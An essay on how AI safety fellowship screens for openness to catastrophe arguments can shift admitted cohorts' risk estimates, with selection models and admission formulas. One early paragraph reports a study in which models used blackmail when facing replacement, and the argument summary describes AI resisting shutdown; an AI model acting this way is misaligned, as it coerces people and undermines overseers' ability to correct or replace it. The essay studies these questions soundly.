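# Why screening for openness to AI risk arguments can still select on risk conclusions

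## What an openness screen is and what would make it neutral

AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from advanced AI systems. Newcomers often enter it through fellowships, funded placements of a few months in which they do a project under an experienced mentor. Places are scarce, and many programmes prefer applicants who will engage seriously with the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. An *openness screen* is a selection step that favours such people without asking them to agree. A *conclusion screen* favours people who already hold a particular view of AI risk. An openness screen can also raise the average level of worry among those who pass it, because people tend to engage with arguments they already find plausible.

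Suppose two applicants have equally good test scores and references. One thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, before 2100. The other thinks the chance is 30%. A person's *risk estimate* is the probability they give to an AI-caused catastrophe, and it means little unless they state the outcome and the date. The programme asks both applicants why they want to work on AI risk, but never asks for their estimates. The essay is easier for the applicant at 30%, because the applicant at 1% has to explain why anyone should spend a career on something that almost certainly won't happen. A good answer is that even a 1% chance of losing everybody is enormous, but this takes more explaining, and a tired assessor may mistake the hedges for lukewarm interest.

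The argument runs roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers train these systems and cannot directly write in the goals they want, so a system may pursue something they never intended. Intelligence alone doesn't fix this, since a very capable system could have almost any goal (the "orthogonality thesis"), and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off ("instrumental convergence"). Competition pushes companies to deploy such systems before anyone knows how to check them. Humans could then permanently lose control or die out.

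Critics dispute every step, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out their objections. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that fellows in its programme put 16 leading models into simulated corporate environments. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. People who already found the argument plausible will probably see a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, while others may consider the test contrived. A person's *prior inclination* is how plausible they find the catastrophe arguments before studying them.

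### What programmes ask for

A programme might want an applicant to be able to do the research, be motivated to keep at it, be open to the catastrophe argument, and agree with that argument. Published criteria rarely distinguish between these four qualities.

Ability is the easiest quality to isolate. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April, it promised to prioritise "research ability, technical judgment, and execution" over specific credentials. It also wanted people interested in safety questions about existing and future systems, but the announcement included no test of motivation about catastrophe. Either of the two applicants could apply without having to defend a risk estimate.

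Anthropic puts a different item at the top of its list for 2026 fellows: being "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the call for a five-month programme at a research centre in Berkeley, uses almost the same phrase. Taken literally, this is a criterion about motivation, which is reasonable because both programmes hope that fellows will move into the field full-time. But nobody is motivated to reduce a risk they think is imaginary. The applicant who puts the risk at 1% can meet the criterion with some explaining, while an equally able engineer who puts it at one in a million probably can't honestly do so. The criterion therefore sets a minimum risk estimate, without specifying what it is.

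GovAI, a London organisation that studies AI policy, mixes the qualities differently. In its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, "team fit" covers taking feedback well, intellectual honesty and willingness to admit doubt, but also "a serious interest in using your career" to work on AI governance. If an assessor gives a single mark for all of these, an honest doubter with no fixed career plans could get the same middling mark as a committed believer who takes criticism badly, and nobody could tell from the mark which quality had decided it.

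MIRI, a research institute long known for its pessimism about advanced AI, comes closer to screening for agreement. "Strong applicants care deeply about existential risk," MIRI wrote of its 2026 technical governance fellowship, meaning the risk of extinction or permanent ruin for humanity. People can care about a risk they think is unlikely, but several of the sample projects concern an international agreement to halt AI development, and few people who put the risk at 1% would choose to spend eight weeks working out how to verify one. In practice this is nearly a conclusion screen, which may be reasonable given that MIRI uses the fellowship to find staff for a team with a settled agenda.

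The nearest thing to an explicit openness screen is a warning from the organisers of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship that the programme may not suit people who believe "predicting future technology is pointless", or who would find discussions about how we know things frustrating. The warning doesn't require applicants to think catastrophe is likely, but it will put off some doubters, because some people set the catastrophe argument aside precisely because they think forecasting is hopeless. The organisers also expect most applicants to know terms like instrumental convergence already. MATS, a large fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, has a more balanced version of that requirement in *Pegah Maham*, its description of a research stream under a policy manager at Google DeepMind. Fellows there should know "the existing arguments and counter-arguments" about loss of control, which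 a well-read critic can do as easily as a believer.

### Three meanings of "open"

Part of the trouble is that "open" can mean at least three things, and an assessor can slide between them without noticing.

The least demanding kind of openness is a willingness to listen. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defends something close to this in *Let Me Think About It More* (2024), where he suggests that an open mind is a commitment to keep thinking about an argument as new information and opportunities arise, with no settled plan about whether to be convinced. Both applicants could be fully open in this sense. The quality of their notes on an unfamiliar paper would be better evidence of it than their risk estimates.

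In a stricter sense, openness means being willing to be persuaded by an argument if you find no flaw in it. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl gives the fullest account in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, where this willingness is always conditional. Suppose you spend significant time with an argument against your view, find each step compelling, and cannot expose a flaw. On Fantl's account, if you would still refuse to lower your confidence, you are closed-minded towards that argument. If you would lower it, you may be open-minded, provided you also follow certain procedural norms and aren't disposed to let your feelings drive your beliefs.

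Engaging with an argument doesn't prove openness, because a person can discuss it for hours having resolved to concede nothing. A low risk estimate doesn't rule openness out either, since the condition concerns what a person would do after examining the argument closely. Fantl allows that someone can fully believe a thing and still be open to arguments against it, so the applicant at 1% can be completely open in this sense. The applicant at 30% may not be, if no argument for safety, however flawless it seemed, would lower their estimate. A screen that looks only at how people treat the case for catastrophe doesn't test for this.

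Fantl's main thesis is that people often shouldn't be open-minded. You can know that an argument is misleading without being able to find the mistake, as with a trick proof that 1 equals 0, and then it shouldn't change your mind. Fantl extends this to controversial subjects, especially for amateurs. If an argument relies on methods you can't assess, your failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. If this also applies to arguments about AI risk, some applicants who say "I can't refute it and I still don't believe it" would be reasoning well but would fail a test of persuadability.

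Ballantyne is sceptical because an amateur's sense that something is obviously false is worth much only if enough relevant evidence has trained it, and on an esoteric topic it hasn't. Amateurs should also notice that an expert in their position would have to become at least a little less confident, and it seems strange that not having done the work should protect their own confidence. This objection looks strong for AI catastrophe to the extent that the question depends on systems unlike any that people have lived with. But it applies to both applicants, because a feeling that catastrophe is obviously coming is no better trained than a feeling that it obviously isn't.

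The remaining meaning is finding the argument worth one's time, and application forms tend to test for it. On the form for the AI Societal Impact Lab's *Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, which covers AI's risks to society in general, applicants get 150 to 200 words to answer "Why do you think the societal risks of AI are worth studying?" To call a question worth studying is partly to guess at the payoff, and the payoff depends on how likely you think it is that there's something there. Of the three meanings, only this one depends directly on prior inclination. (Prior inclination can still affect whether someone finds each step of an argument compelling, but the willingness to move if they do is a separate trait.)

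The dependence is only partial, because people also study things out of curiosity or to refute them, and a funder can make room for that. *Debating AI Existential Risk*, a call from the Institute for Humane Studies, an American academic non-profit, invites scholars to weigh whether the social, political and economic mechanisms behind AI risk are practical at all, which gives doubters an obvious reason to apply. The call also describes a "nightmarish future" that we might reach "or not", and it stresses the limits of prediction. That might well draw more doubters than believers, so an openness screen can tilt in either direction.

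### Two standards of neutrality

"Neutral" has two meanings too. A screen has *equal-outcome neutrality* if the admitted group has the same spread of risk estimates as the qualified applicants. For example, if 40% of qualified applicants put the risk below 5%, about 40% of those admitted do as well. A screen has *equal-treatment neutrality* if two equally able and equally open applicants have the same chance of admission whatever their risk estimates. For example, our applicants at 1% and 30% might each have a one in ten chance. A screen can meet one standard and fail the other when openness and risk estimates are correlated among applicants.

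Some programmes openly depart from equal treatment. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on preventing suffering on a vast scale in the far future, which it calls s-risk. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* mainly targets people seriously considering a move into s-risk research. Applicants with other motivations are welcome, but "the bar for acceptance will likely be higher". To the extent that motivation follows risk estimates, two equally able and open people face different bars, though they know this in advance. A commitment to variety helps with equal outcomes only if it includes variety in views on AI risk. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* promises intellectual diversity and bipartisanship, but a cohort split evenly between Republicans and Democrats could still agree almost entirely about AI risk.

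The *shift* is the average risk estimate of those admitted minus the average of those who applied. It is a useful summary but not a test of neutrality. A screen that turned away everyone below 1% and everyone above 80% could leave the average unchanged and still remove much of the spread. A coding test that happened to remove more worried applicants than relaxed ones would produce a shift without breaching equal-outcome neutrality, which compares the admitted only with the *qualified*.

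The shift also excludes anyone who never applied. When MATS opened applications for its Winter 2027 cohort, it described reducing risks from powerful AI as "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". Some people who doubt that will have decided not to apply.

The plain average of two risk estimates, 1% and 30%, is 15.5%. It would hardly change if the lower estimate were one in a million, although that is a very different opinion. Averaging *log-odds* handles this better. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). With natural logarithms, 1% becomes about −4.6 and 30% about −0.85. Their midpoint is about −2.7, which converts back to roughly 6%. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, so a step that doubles the odds raises a 1% estimate to about 2% and a 30% estimate to about 46%.

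A cohort can end up more worried than its applicants in two ways. *Selection* changes a group's average view through who enters it. If the programme takes an applicant who puts the risk at 30% and rejects one who puts it at 1%, the average rises without anyone changing their mind. *Persuasion* changes the average when members change their minds after engaging, as when the applicant at 1% gets in, reads for three months, and leaves at 10%. The two need different remedies. The organisers of ERA, a fellowship on existential risk, reported in 2023 that there was no "orthodoxy" among fellows about how to approach the subject, and that they had taken active steps to make this clear. Those steps are a sensible guard against pressure inside a programme, but they don't change who was admitted.

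### Why a shift matters

Surveys of people who work in AI safety report their average probability of catastrophe, and readers naturally treat that average as the conclusion of those who have studied the question most closely. If selection produced part of the average, that part reflects what people thought before they entered the field. The average could still be right, since people who find the argument plausible at first sight may be better judges of it, but showing that they are would take evidence other than the average itself.

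Fellowships also supply the people who decide what the field works on. MATS, which sought "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety research" for its summer 2026 programme, reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. About 2,200 people applied that summer for about 120 places, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, so even small preferences in selection can affect who gets in. Constellation says it wants Astra fellows who will "shape the threat models that the rest of the field runs on". One precedent is AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, which began as a project in Astra's first cohort.

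The link is most direct in programmes that produce forecasts. The intended readers of work from MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track include AI companies' policy teams, national security analysts and funders. The programme's primary requirements are strong motivation to contribute to AI safety and evidence of aptitude or relevant experience. Individual mentors can counter this selection. One stream in the track describes its ideal candidate as someone like the economist Robin Hanson, who has spent years arguing against the standard case for AI catastrophe.

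## Why people who engage with the arguments are often already inclined to accept them

Critics like Hanson are rare, because most people who find the case for AI catastrophe weak have other things to do than spend years answering it. So the people who know the case well are often those who thought from the start that it might have merit. Limited time is enough to start this pattern, even if nobody is closed-minded and no programme asks applicants what they believe.

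### Deciding whether to start

Someone who hears an unfamiliar claim has to decide whether to study it. Let *p* be how plausible they find it at first, *V* the value to them of finding out about it if it's true, and *c* the cost of studying it. Roughly, they will study it if

*p* × *V* > *c*

which is the same as *p* > *c*/*V*. Suppose an engineer would need 100 hours to work through the main writings on AI risk. If the risk is real, finding out would be worth 5,000 hours of her time, because she could switch to more useful work. Her threshold is then 100/5,000, or 2%. If she starts at 30%, she expects 1,500 hours' worth of benefit and begins reading. A colleague at 1% expects 50 hours' worth and doesn't bother. Neither is making a mistake, but if everyone in the office follows this rule, everyone there who has read the material had a prior inclination above 2% before opening it.

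A believer might object that *V* should be far larger when everyone's survival is at stake. Raising *V* to 500,000 hours lowers the threshold to 0.02%, so the colleague at 1% should start reading too. That is a fair point about the colleague, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million is still below the threshold. Many religions and political movements also claim that the stakes are enormous, and nobody has 100 hours to spend on each of them.

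The rule is also crude because study is useful only if it might change what you do. By that standard, the undecided have more reason to read than people who are already sure of either catastrophe or safety. But people sure of catastrophe tend to read anyway, since it's part of working on the problem, and people who think there is no problem have no such reason.

Some people keep engaging with the arguments without being convinced. In her Oakland talk *Will AI end everything?*, the researcher Katja Grace recalls her first day in America, in 2008, when her host urged her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't persuaded but said she would think about it, and she was still thinking about it when she gave the talk. Having met someone keen to discuss the subject probably made it easier to keep thinking about it.

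Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI's grand promises since the 1960s, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. AI has since done much that he thought it couldn't, but his refusal made sense given what he believed then, and it kept a strong doubter out of the results.

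In the same poll, the groups with the highest response rates were also the most worried. Among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, 65% replied, and on average they gave a 24% chance that such AI would be an existential catastrophe if anyone built it. Among Greek AI researchers, 10% replied, and they gave an average of 6%. The other two groups fell in between on both measures, and the one with the higher response rate gave the higher estimate. This is only suggestive, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two most responsive groups attended, which gave those people another reason to reply. Still, weighting each group by the number of people who received the questionnaire lowers the overall average from 18% to about 12%.

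### Leaving when a round fails to convince

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length an essay by the economist Philip Trammell that models what happens after that first decision. (Noosphere89 is a user of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk.) In the model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling each person finds that round is its "true strength" plus a random error that averages zero, so some people overrate it and others underrate it. Those who don't find it compelling enough leave. The rest raise their remaining objections, the advocate answers with a second round, and the process repeats.

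Suppose 1,000 people start, and after each round of arguments, 40% of those remaining are convinced and continue while the rest leave. Then 400 remain after the first round, 160 after the second and 64 after the third. Those 64 found every round convincing, and so did everyone else they know who has stayed with the subject as long as they have. But if all 1,000 had heard all three rounds, the great majority would have found at least one unconvincing.

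Suppose 1,000 people start hearing arguments about AI risk, and 600 leave unconvinced after the first round, 240 after the second and 96 after the third. Of these 936 doubters, 840 (about 90%) never heard the third round, so a believer who asks whether a doubter has heard it will usually find that they haven't. But among the people who did hear it, the 96 who rejected it outnumber the 64 who accepted it. The remaining group looks unanimous only because those 96 no longer come to the meetings.

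Whether it is true that "most people who have engaged with the arguments agree" can therefore depend, even within the same group, on whether "engaged" means having heard the arguments or having stayed afterwards. A screening programme that tests whether applicants know the third-round arguments draws on 160 people, of whom 64 (40%) believe, while one that rewards a long record of involvement draws mostly on those 64.

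In this version, the 64 remain only by chance, and about 38 of them would leave after a fourth round of the same strength. One reader objected that if real believers were like this, a single good counter-argument would quickly reduce their number, which it usually doesn't. The reader suspected that people reach mistaken minority views mainly through systematic bias.

A small change to the model deals with this objection. Suppose half of the 1,000 are already inclined towards the claim and have a 60% chance of continuing after each round, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average at the start is still 40%, and 400 people get through the first round. But 200 now get through the second and 112 the third. The share continuing rises from 40% to 50% to 56%, though the arguments haven't got any better, and 108 of the 112 survivors come from the inclined half. Most of those who hear the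 third round now accept it, which is closer to what Trammell describes, and prior inclination explains this better than luck does.

Real people don't hear arguments in rounds. Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, suggested that they sample all the arguments at different speeds and get fed up with the subject as a whole, but thought this would make little difference. Some people who stay are not believers at first but change their minds after engaging with the arguments, as several newcomers did at a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

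In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, the user 1a3orn points out that a movement with a weak opening argument will meet fewer objections later on. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first round of arguments, but only 10% get past it, and 40% get past each later round. Then 100 people hear the second round and 40 hear the third, which 24 reject, compared with 96 if 40% had got past every round. 1a3orn compares this to email scams with an obviously suspicious story, which puts off everyone except the people likely to pay. A programme that opens its call for applications with a very strong claim about AI could unintentionally lose its best critics the same way, and its organisers might then be pleased that few applicants raise serious objections.

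### A chain of plausible steps

Trammell also considers a claim that rests on a long chain of individually plausible steps. Suppose there are five steps, 80% of people accept each one, and accepting one step doesn't affect the chance of accepting another. Then about 33% of people (0.8⁵) accept all five, and the other two thirds reject the conclusion.

Whichever step one of those sceptics rejects first, 80% of people accept it, so each sceptic would lose a vote on her objection by four to one. A believer who debated them one at a time in front of a fair audience would win every debate, and might reasonably wonder why so many people still disagree. Trammell says that this leaves believers in an "extremely secure-feeling position". They would be in that position whether or not the claim was true.

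The standard case for AI catastrophe has about five steps. An engineer might doubt that companies will build systems that outperform people, while a psychologist might accept that but doubt that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The forum comment *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* raises the concern that arguments of this kind are far more qualitative than their supporters appreciate, which makes selection more dangerous. You can show someone who doubts a calculation where they went wrong, but sensible people can disagree about what goals intelligent systems tend to have.

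In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere reports something very like Trammell's chain. Some keen advocates had told him, in effect, that each newcomer rejects the case for their own peculiar reason, so advocates can win anyone over, but only by talking to people individually. Advocates would say this if all the objections were poor, but also if each objection persuaded a different fifth of the audience.

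The 33% figure assumes that people's doubts about different steps are independent. If the same 80% of people accepted every step, 80% would accept the conclusion, which would mostly resolve the puzzle. If a different fifth of people rejected each step, nobody would accept the conclusion, even though 80% would still accept any given step.

It also depends on the case being a chain. Many people who worry about AI think there are several separate routes to disaster, any of which would be enough. Suppose there are five such routes and 20% of people find each one credible, independently of the others. Then about 67% find at least one credible, even though 80% reject any given route. The sceptics would then win the debate about each route and not understand why they were in the minority. Sempere leans towards the chain but isn't sure. Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI,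 finds the argument for several routes convincing, but he wrote in reply to Sempere that nobody had made it well enough to rule out reasonable disagreement.

### Taking agreement for serious thought

Many doubters have already dropped out by the time applications reach an assessor. The assessor can screen out more of them by treating agreement as a sign of careful thought. One forum commenter wrote that they mostly ignored people's opinions about AI risk until those people had shown they could reason seriously about "weird futures". The commenter knew of nobody who had done so and also put the risk below about 10%, though they wondered whether Hanson might be an exception.

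People who expect the future to be fairly ordinary, or who think nobody can do much to steer it, have little reason to show that they can reason about strange scenarios. It's reasonable to prefer the opinions of people who can reason about a subject, but counting only those who have shown it can exclude these skeptics. Another commenter compared this to tax policy, which they had never shown they could reason about because they thought the long-term future mattered more. A tax enthusiast who therefore ignored their view of what matters would end up listening only to other tax enthusiasts. This commenter wanted much more work on existential risk, so they weren't arguing for their own position. They also listed people who had reasoned seriously about the future and seemed to put the risk below 10%, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel, whose estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI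 this century was at most 1%.

The first commenter may have judged everyone's reasoning without regard to their conclusions and then noticed a pattern, or may have taken someone's reasoning less seriously because their estimate was low. An outsider can't tell which, and the commenter may not know either. Someone who thinks the case for catastrophe is sound will naturally suspect that a person who has studied it and still puts the risk at 1% has missed something. A mathematics examiner can fairly make that judgment because the answer is known, but the answer on AI risk is in dispute. An assessor who marks people down for getting it "wrong" is therefore screening for conclusions instead of openness.

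Raemon, a LessWrong user who commented on Noosphere89's post, had a better reason for discounting critics. For a while Raemon held back from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because it was complicated and a clever arguer might make it convincing even if it was false. Reading critics' replies, including Hanson's, helped change Raemon's mind over about four years. The critics had engaged with the case, but badly, and didn't seem to understand or address its main points. Raemon has since found critics who address most of those points. Their arguments still haven't convinced Raemon that AI isn't extremely risky, though some of the arguments suggest different views about what to do.

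This reply shows that you can learn something from the content of criticism that you can't learn by counting critics. If able people work hard to refute a claim and fail, their failure is evidence for the claim. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but thought the evidence could only be weak because selection was so strong and so hard to remove.

Noosphere89 seems right about the early replies. In the first worked example, 600 of the 936 doubters had heard only one round of argument, so their objections would mostly be ones that the second round answers. You would expect a lot of poor criticism even if the claim were false, because people who think a subject is a waste of time don't prepare well before saying so. The later critics are better evidence, but Raemon was already persuaded when judging them. It would be useful to know what an undecided reader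 thought of the same exchanges.

Even when doubters stay for the discussion, people disagree about whether they have engaged with the arguments. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated catastrophic risks and were supposed to debate them. Someone cited the tournament as a sign that superforecasters give lower estimates even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. One participant, steven0461, in *All of steven0461's Comments + Replies*, disagreed that most of them had engaged in any depth, and a second participant said the same about their own group. Both were there and may well be right. But if people decide what counts as depth only after seeing the estimates, they can explain away any disagreement.

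### The comparison with religious apologists

Sempere put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10% and objected to much higher estimates, such as 80% by 2070. One of his reasons was a selection effect in the arguments themselves. He thought a small but intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for worrying about advanced AI, while no community had put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

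He backed this up with excerpts from a casual conversation among members of his forecasting team, Samotsvety. One of them guessed that Christian apologists, who defend their religion by argument, sincerely feel they are winning on the merits, as do libertarians and Marxists. They have answered all the usual objections in an FAQ, and their opponents have never heard the answers. There are also many more full-time apologists than full-time anti-apologists. Even a fair-minded reader would find that the arguments seemed to favor one side. Another example was Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence, which take some work to understand and then more work to see what is wrong with them.

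The forecasters applied this to AI. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million probably won't devote their career to being the field's dissident. This is more worrying when the people who disengage are otherwise good judges. The forecasters mentioned neuroscientists who doubted that just making AI models bigger would get very far, engineers who found progress plodding (a reason that has looked weaker since 2023), and policy specialists who expected things to be basically safe by default. The forecasters thought that any of these people, if pressed to explain their doubts, would probably give a weak argument to which the AI risk community had a good reply. If the same person worked on the question for years, the sceptical case might become far more competitive.

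One forecaster also noticed that people kept naming Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, as sceptics, though both still thought AI was a very big deal. If even the most doubtful people in a discussion think this, most people who disagree have already dropped out of it.

The forecasters' point was that the feeling of winning every argument doesn't show that you are right, because people who are wrong have it too. They didn't claim that worrying about AI is a kind of religion. One of them recalled that defenders of evolution, which is true, had built up similar collections of answers to creationists.

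Philosophy of religion gives some idea of how large the effect can be. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that about 67% of philosophers in one large survey accept atheism or lean towards it. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 70 out of 101 in an earlier survey accepted theism or leaned towards it. The essay argues that if anyone is an expert on God, these specialists are. This is similar to asking whether critics of AI risk arguments have engaged with them. An atheist will answer that most of the specialists are theists because believers are the ones who choose the subject.

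The atheist has some evidence for this. Critics of the philosophy of religion often say that upbringing and education have too much influence on it. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked academic philosophers of religion about the role of such factors in their work. When describing how their beliefs had changed, 11.8% reported moving to atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% reported moving to theism. If they remember accurately, studying the arguments did not create the theist majority, and most of the theists must already have been theists when they entered the field. This doesn't settle whether God exists, or show that people in AI safety arrive convinced to the same degree.

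Bensinger thought Sempere was making too much of selection. He wrote that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. People probably say twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, for example, but nobody concludes that we can't judge whether twelve-syllable sentences are true. In his view, when a debate has gone on for decades with plenty of advocates on both sides, selection usually means that a reader needs a few more minutes to find the best arguments. He also thought that extra effort on one side matters less as time passes. Having ten times as many people look for reasons to worry greatly affects who finds the tenth argument but has little effect on who finds the thousandth.

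Bensinger also disputed the direction of the effect. MIRI's original aim was to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. He said its founder saw the danger only after examining his assumption that everything would go well, and that an early donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving once he found MIRI too gloomy. AI researchers in general, a much larger group, have financial and social reasons to play down the danger. Bensinger concluded that selection was a real but minor factor, and that its most important example lowers estimates of the risk.

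A critic would therefore have to say how strong the selection is and which conclusion it favors, not just that it exists. The story about MIRI's founder is also a real exception to the rule that only people already inclined to accept the arguments engage with them, though it is weaker evidence about people who joined later, when MIRI was already known for its pessimism.

But Bensinger's main advice, to go and find the arguments, helps only readers who will judge them for themselves. It doesn't help a funder or a minister who wants to use the field's average opinion as a shortcut, because that average still depends on who stayed. His point about the thousandth argument also assumes that people have already found the good sceptical arguments. The forecasters worried that finding these might take years of work by people who don't want to do it, and Sempere remarked that nobody draws a salary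 from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute".

### Sound arguments also produce believers

Nearly everyone who has worked through Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number accepts it, and most people who disliked mathematics at school have never seen it. So a sound argument can also produce a small group of well-informed believers among many people who haven't engaged with it. This is the simplest reply to Trammell, and it's correct. If the case for AI catastrophe is sound, people who study it should tend to become convinced, and we shouldn't discount their judgment because they agree with it.

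Trammell's model fits both possibilities. Here is what happens to 1,000 people when each round of argument is weak, middling or strong:

| Chance of continuing after each round | Left after round 1 | Left after round 2 | Left after round 3 | Believers among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 40% | 400 | 160 | 64 | 100% |
| 80% | 800 | 640 | 512 | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row. By Bayes' rule, the odds you give to a claim after seeing some evidence equal your earlier odds multiplied by

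P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

In the model, everyone who remains agrees whether the arguments are good or bad. The probability of agreement is therefore 1 in either case, so the ratio is 1 and your odds should stay the same. Neither the group's unanimity nor the filter that produced it is evidence for or against the arguments.

The number of people who remain varies with the strength of the arguments, but you can learn from it only if you know how many started. A group of 64 believers could be what remains of 125 people who heard strong arguments, 1,000 who heard middling ones, or 64,000 who heard weak ones. Movements know roughly how many members they have, but they rarely know how many people read half an article and stopped. Even the starting number would show only how convincing the arguments are, not whether they are correct, because people can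 find a false claim convincing and a true one may be hard to explain.

Noosphere89 adds that ability in some fields is very unequal. In theoretical physics, a few people can reach the right answer long before there is enough evidence to convince everyone else, as Einstein did with general relativity. A small group with an extreme opinion might therefore be the only people able to follow the argument, or they might just be the people a filter selected, and it is hard to tell which from outside. According to a passage Noosphere89 quotes, ability may matter less in machine learning than in pure mathematics, because so much of the progress in machine learning has come from experiments and engineering. If so, saying that critics can't follow the argument is a weaker defence of AI risk claims than it would be of a theorem.

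Trammell's thought experiment suggests that it would be more informative to choose people at random, make them hear all the arguments, and see what they think. Without such an experiment, the most useful evidence comes from people who kept studying the case even though they doubted it. A programme probably learns more about the strength of the arguments from one fellow who arrives putting the risk at 1% and leaves putting it at 10%, after reading and debating the arguments thoroughly, than from ten who arrive at 30% and stay there.

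## Calculating how far a screen shifts risk estimates

Whether selection is a minor factor, as Bensinger thought, or a major one depends on how strict the screen is and how closely the qualities it rewards correlate with people's risk estimates. You can quantify both, and for a single screen, those two numbers and the spread of opinion among applicants are enough to calculate the shift.

### Screens that rank applicants

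Suppose a farmer keeps the heaviest tenth of her calves for breeding. Heavy calves tend to be tall, so the ones she keeps will also be taller on average than the full group, even though she never measured their height. How much taller depends on how far their average weight exceeds the group's and how strongly height and weight are correlated. Similarly, if a fellowship admits the top-scoring tenth of its applicants and scores are correlated with risk estimates, the average risk estimate among those admitted will differ from the average among all applicants.

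Breeders call the first of these quantities *selection intensity*, or *i*. *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, a page from Groen Kennisnet's Dutch agricultural wiki, defines it as how far the selected animals' average lies above the whole herd's average, in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution about 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. If scores are normally distributed, *i* depends only on the share selected. The table in the wiki's *Appendix* gives 1.400 for the top 20%, 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.063 for the top 5%.

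The other quantity is the correlation *r* between applicants' scores and their risk estimates in log-odds. It runs from −1 to 1. An applicant whose score is one standard deviation above average has, on average, a risk estimate *r* standard deviations above average. The admitted group's scores are *i* standard deviations above average, so its risk estimates are *r* × *i* standard deviations above average. In log-odds, this gives

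shift = *r* × *i* × *SD*

where *SD* is the standard deviation of the applicants' risk estimates.

In an invented example, the applicants' estimates are centred on 5%, which is −2.94 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of the applicants then put the risk somewhere between 1% and 19%. The programme admits the top 10%, and *r* is 0.3. The shift is 0.3 × 1.755 × 1.5, or about 0.79. Adding that to −2.94 gives −2.15, which converts back to about 10%. If *r* is 0.5, the shift is 1.32 and the centre moves to about 16%. Here is where the centre ends up for other values:

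| | Top 20% admitted | Top 10% admitted | Top 5% admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| *r* = 0.3 | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| *r* = 0.5 | 13% | 16% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.3 can double the typical estimate, but the assessors would have trouble noticing the correlation. If they picked two applicants at random, the one with the higher score would have the higher risk estimate only about 60% of the time.

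Making a screen much stricter increases the shift only moderately. Going from the top 20% to the top 5% leaves a quarter as many places but raises *i* by less than half. MATS had places for roughly 5.5% of its summer 2026 applicants. If it had filled them by ranking everybody on one score, *i* would have been about 2.0. Lowering *r* will usually reduce the shift more than admitting more people. A negative *r* shifts estimates downwards. At *r* = −0.3, the risk estimates of the top 10% would be centred on about 2%.

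These figures describe the typical fellow. Surveys often report the plain average of the percentages, which is higher because a few very high estimates pull it up. In the example, this average is about 10% among applicants. Among those admitted, it is about 17% if *r* is 0.3 and about 23% if *r* is 0.5.

Programmes rarely admit people for openness alone, and the other criteria dilute its effect. Suppose the score adds up four equally weighted marks, for research ability, references, a coding test and openness. The marks are unrelated to one another, and only the openness mark correlates with risk estimates, at 0.6. The correlation for the whole score is then 0.6/√4, or 0.3. A correlation of 0.6 would be high for a mark based on careful reading, but may be realistic for one based on an essay about why AI risk deserves a career. A programme has to estimate the real value of *r* from its own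 records.

### What the ranking formula assumes

The formula assumes that the programme admits strictly by score, that scores are roughly normal, and that the pool is large. (The best of ten applicants is on average only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, not 1.755.) The formula gives the expected shift, and the actual shift in a cohort of 20 could easily be 0.3 log-odds higher or lower by chance.

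It also assumes that risk estimates rise with scores in roughly a straight line, which may not hold at the ends of the range.

 

Suppose assessors mark people down for putting the risk below 1% but treat estimates of 10% and 40% alike. The correlation then comes entirely from the bottom of the range, and a higher score stops predicting a higher estimate near the top, so the formula overstates the shift. If assessors mark down both extremes, *r* could be close to zero even though the spread narrows. Log-odds are also infinite for anyone who answers 0% or 100%, so the programme has to replace those answers with something like 0.1% and 99.9%, and the values it chooses affect the standard deviation.

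An exact formula avoids most of these assumptions. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng introduced it in 2018 to analyse errors in surveys, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) sets it out. Adapted to admissions, it is

shift = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *SD*

where *f* is the share admitted and *ρ* is the correlation between an applicant's risk estimate and whether they got in (1 for yes, 0 for no). If *f* is 10%, the square root is 3. The first example, with *r* at 0.3, corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.18, and 0.18 × 3 × 1.5 again gives roughly 0.8.

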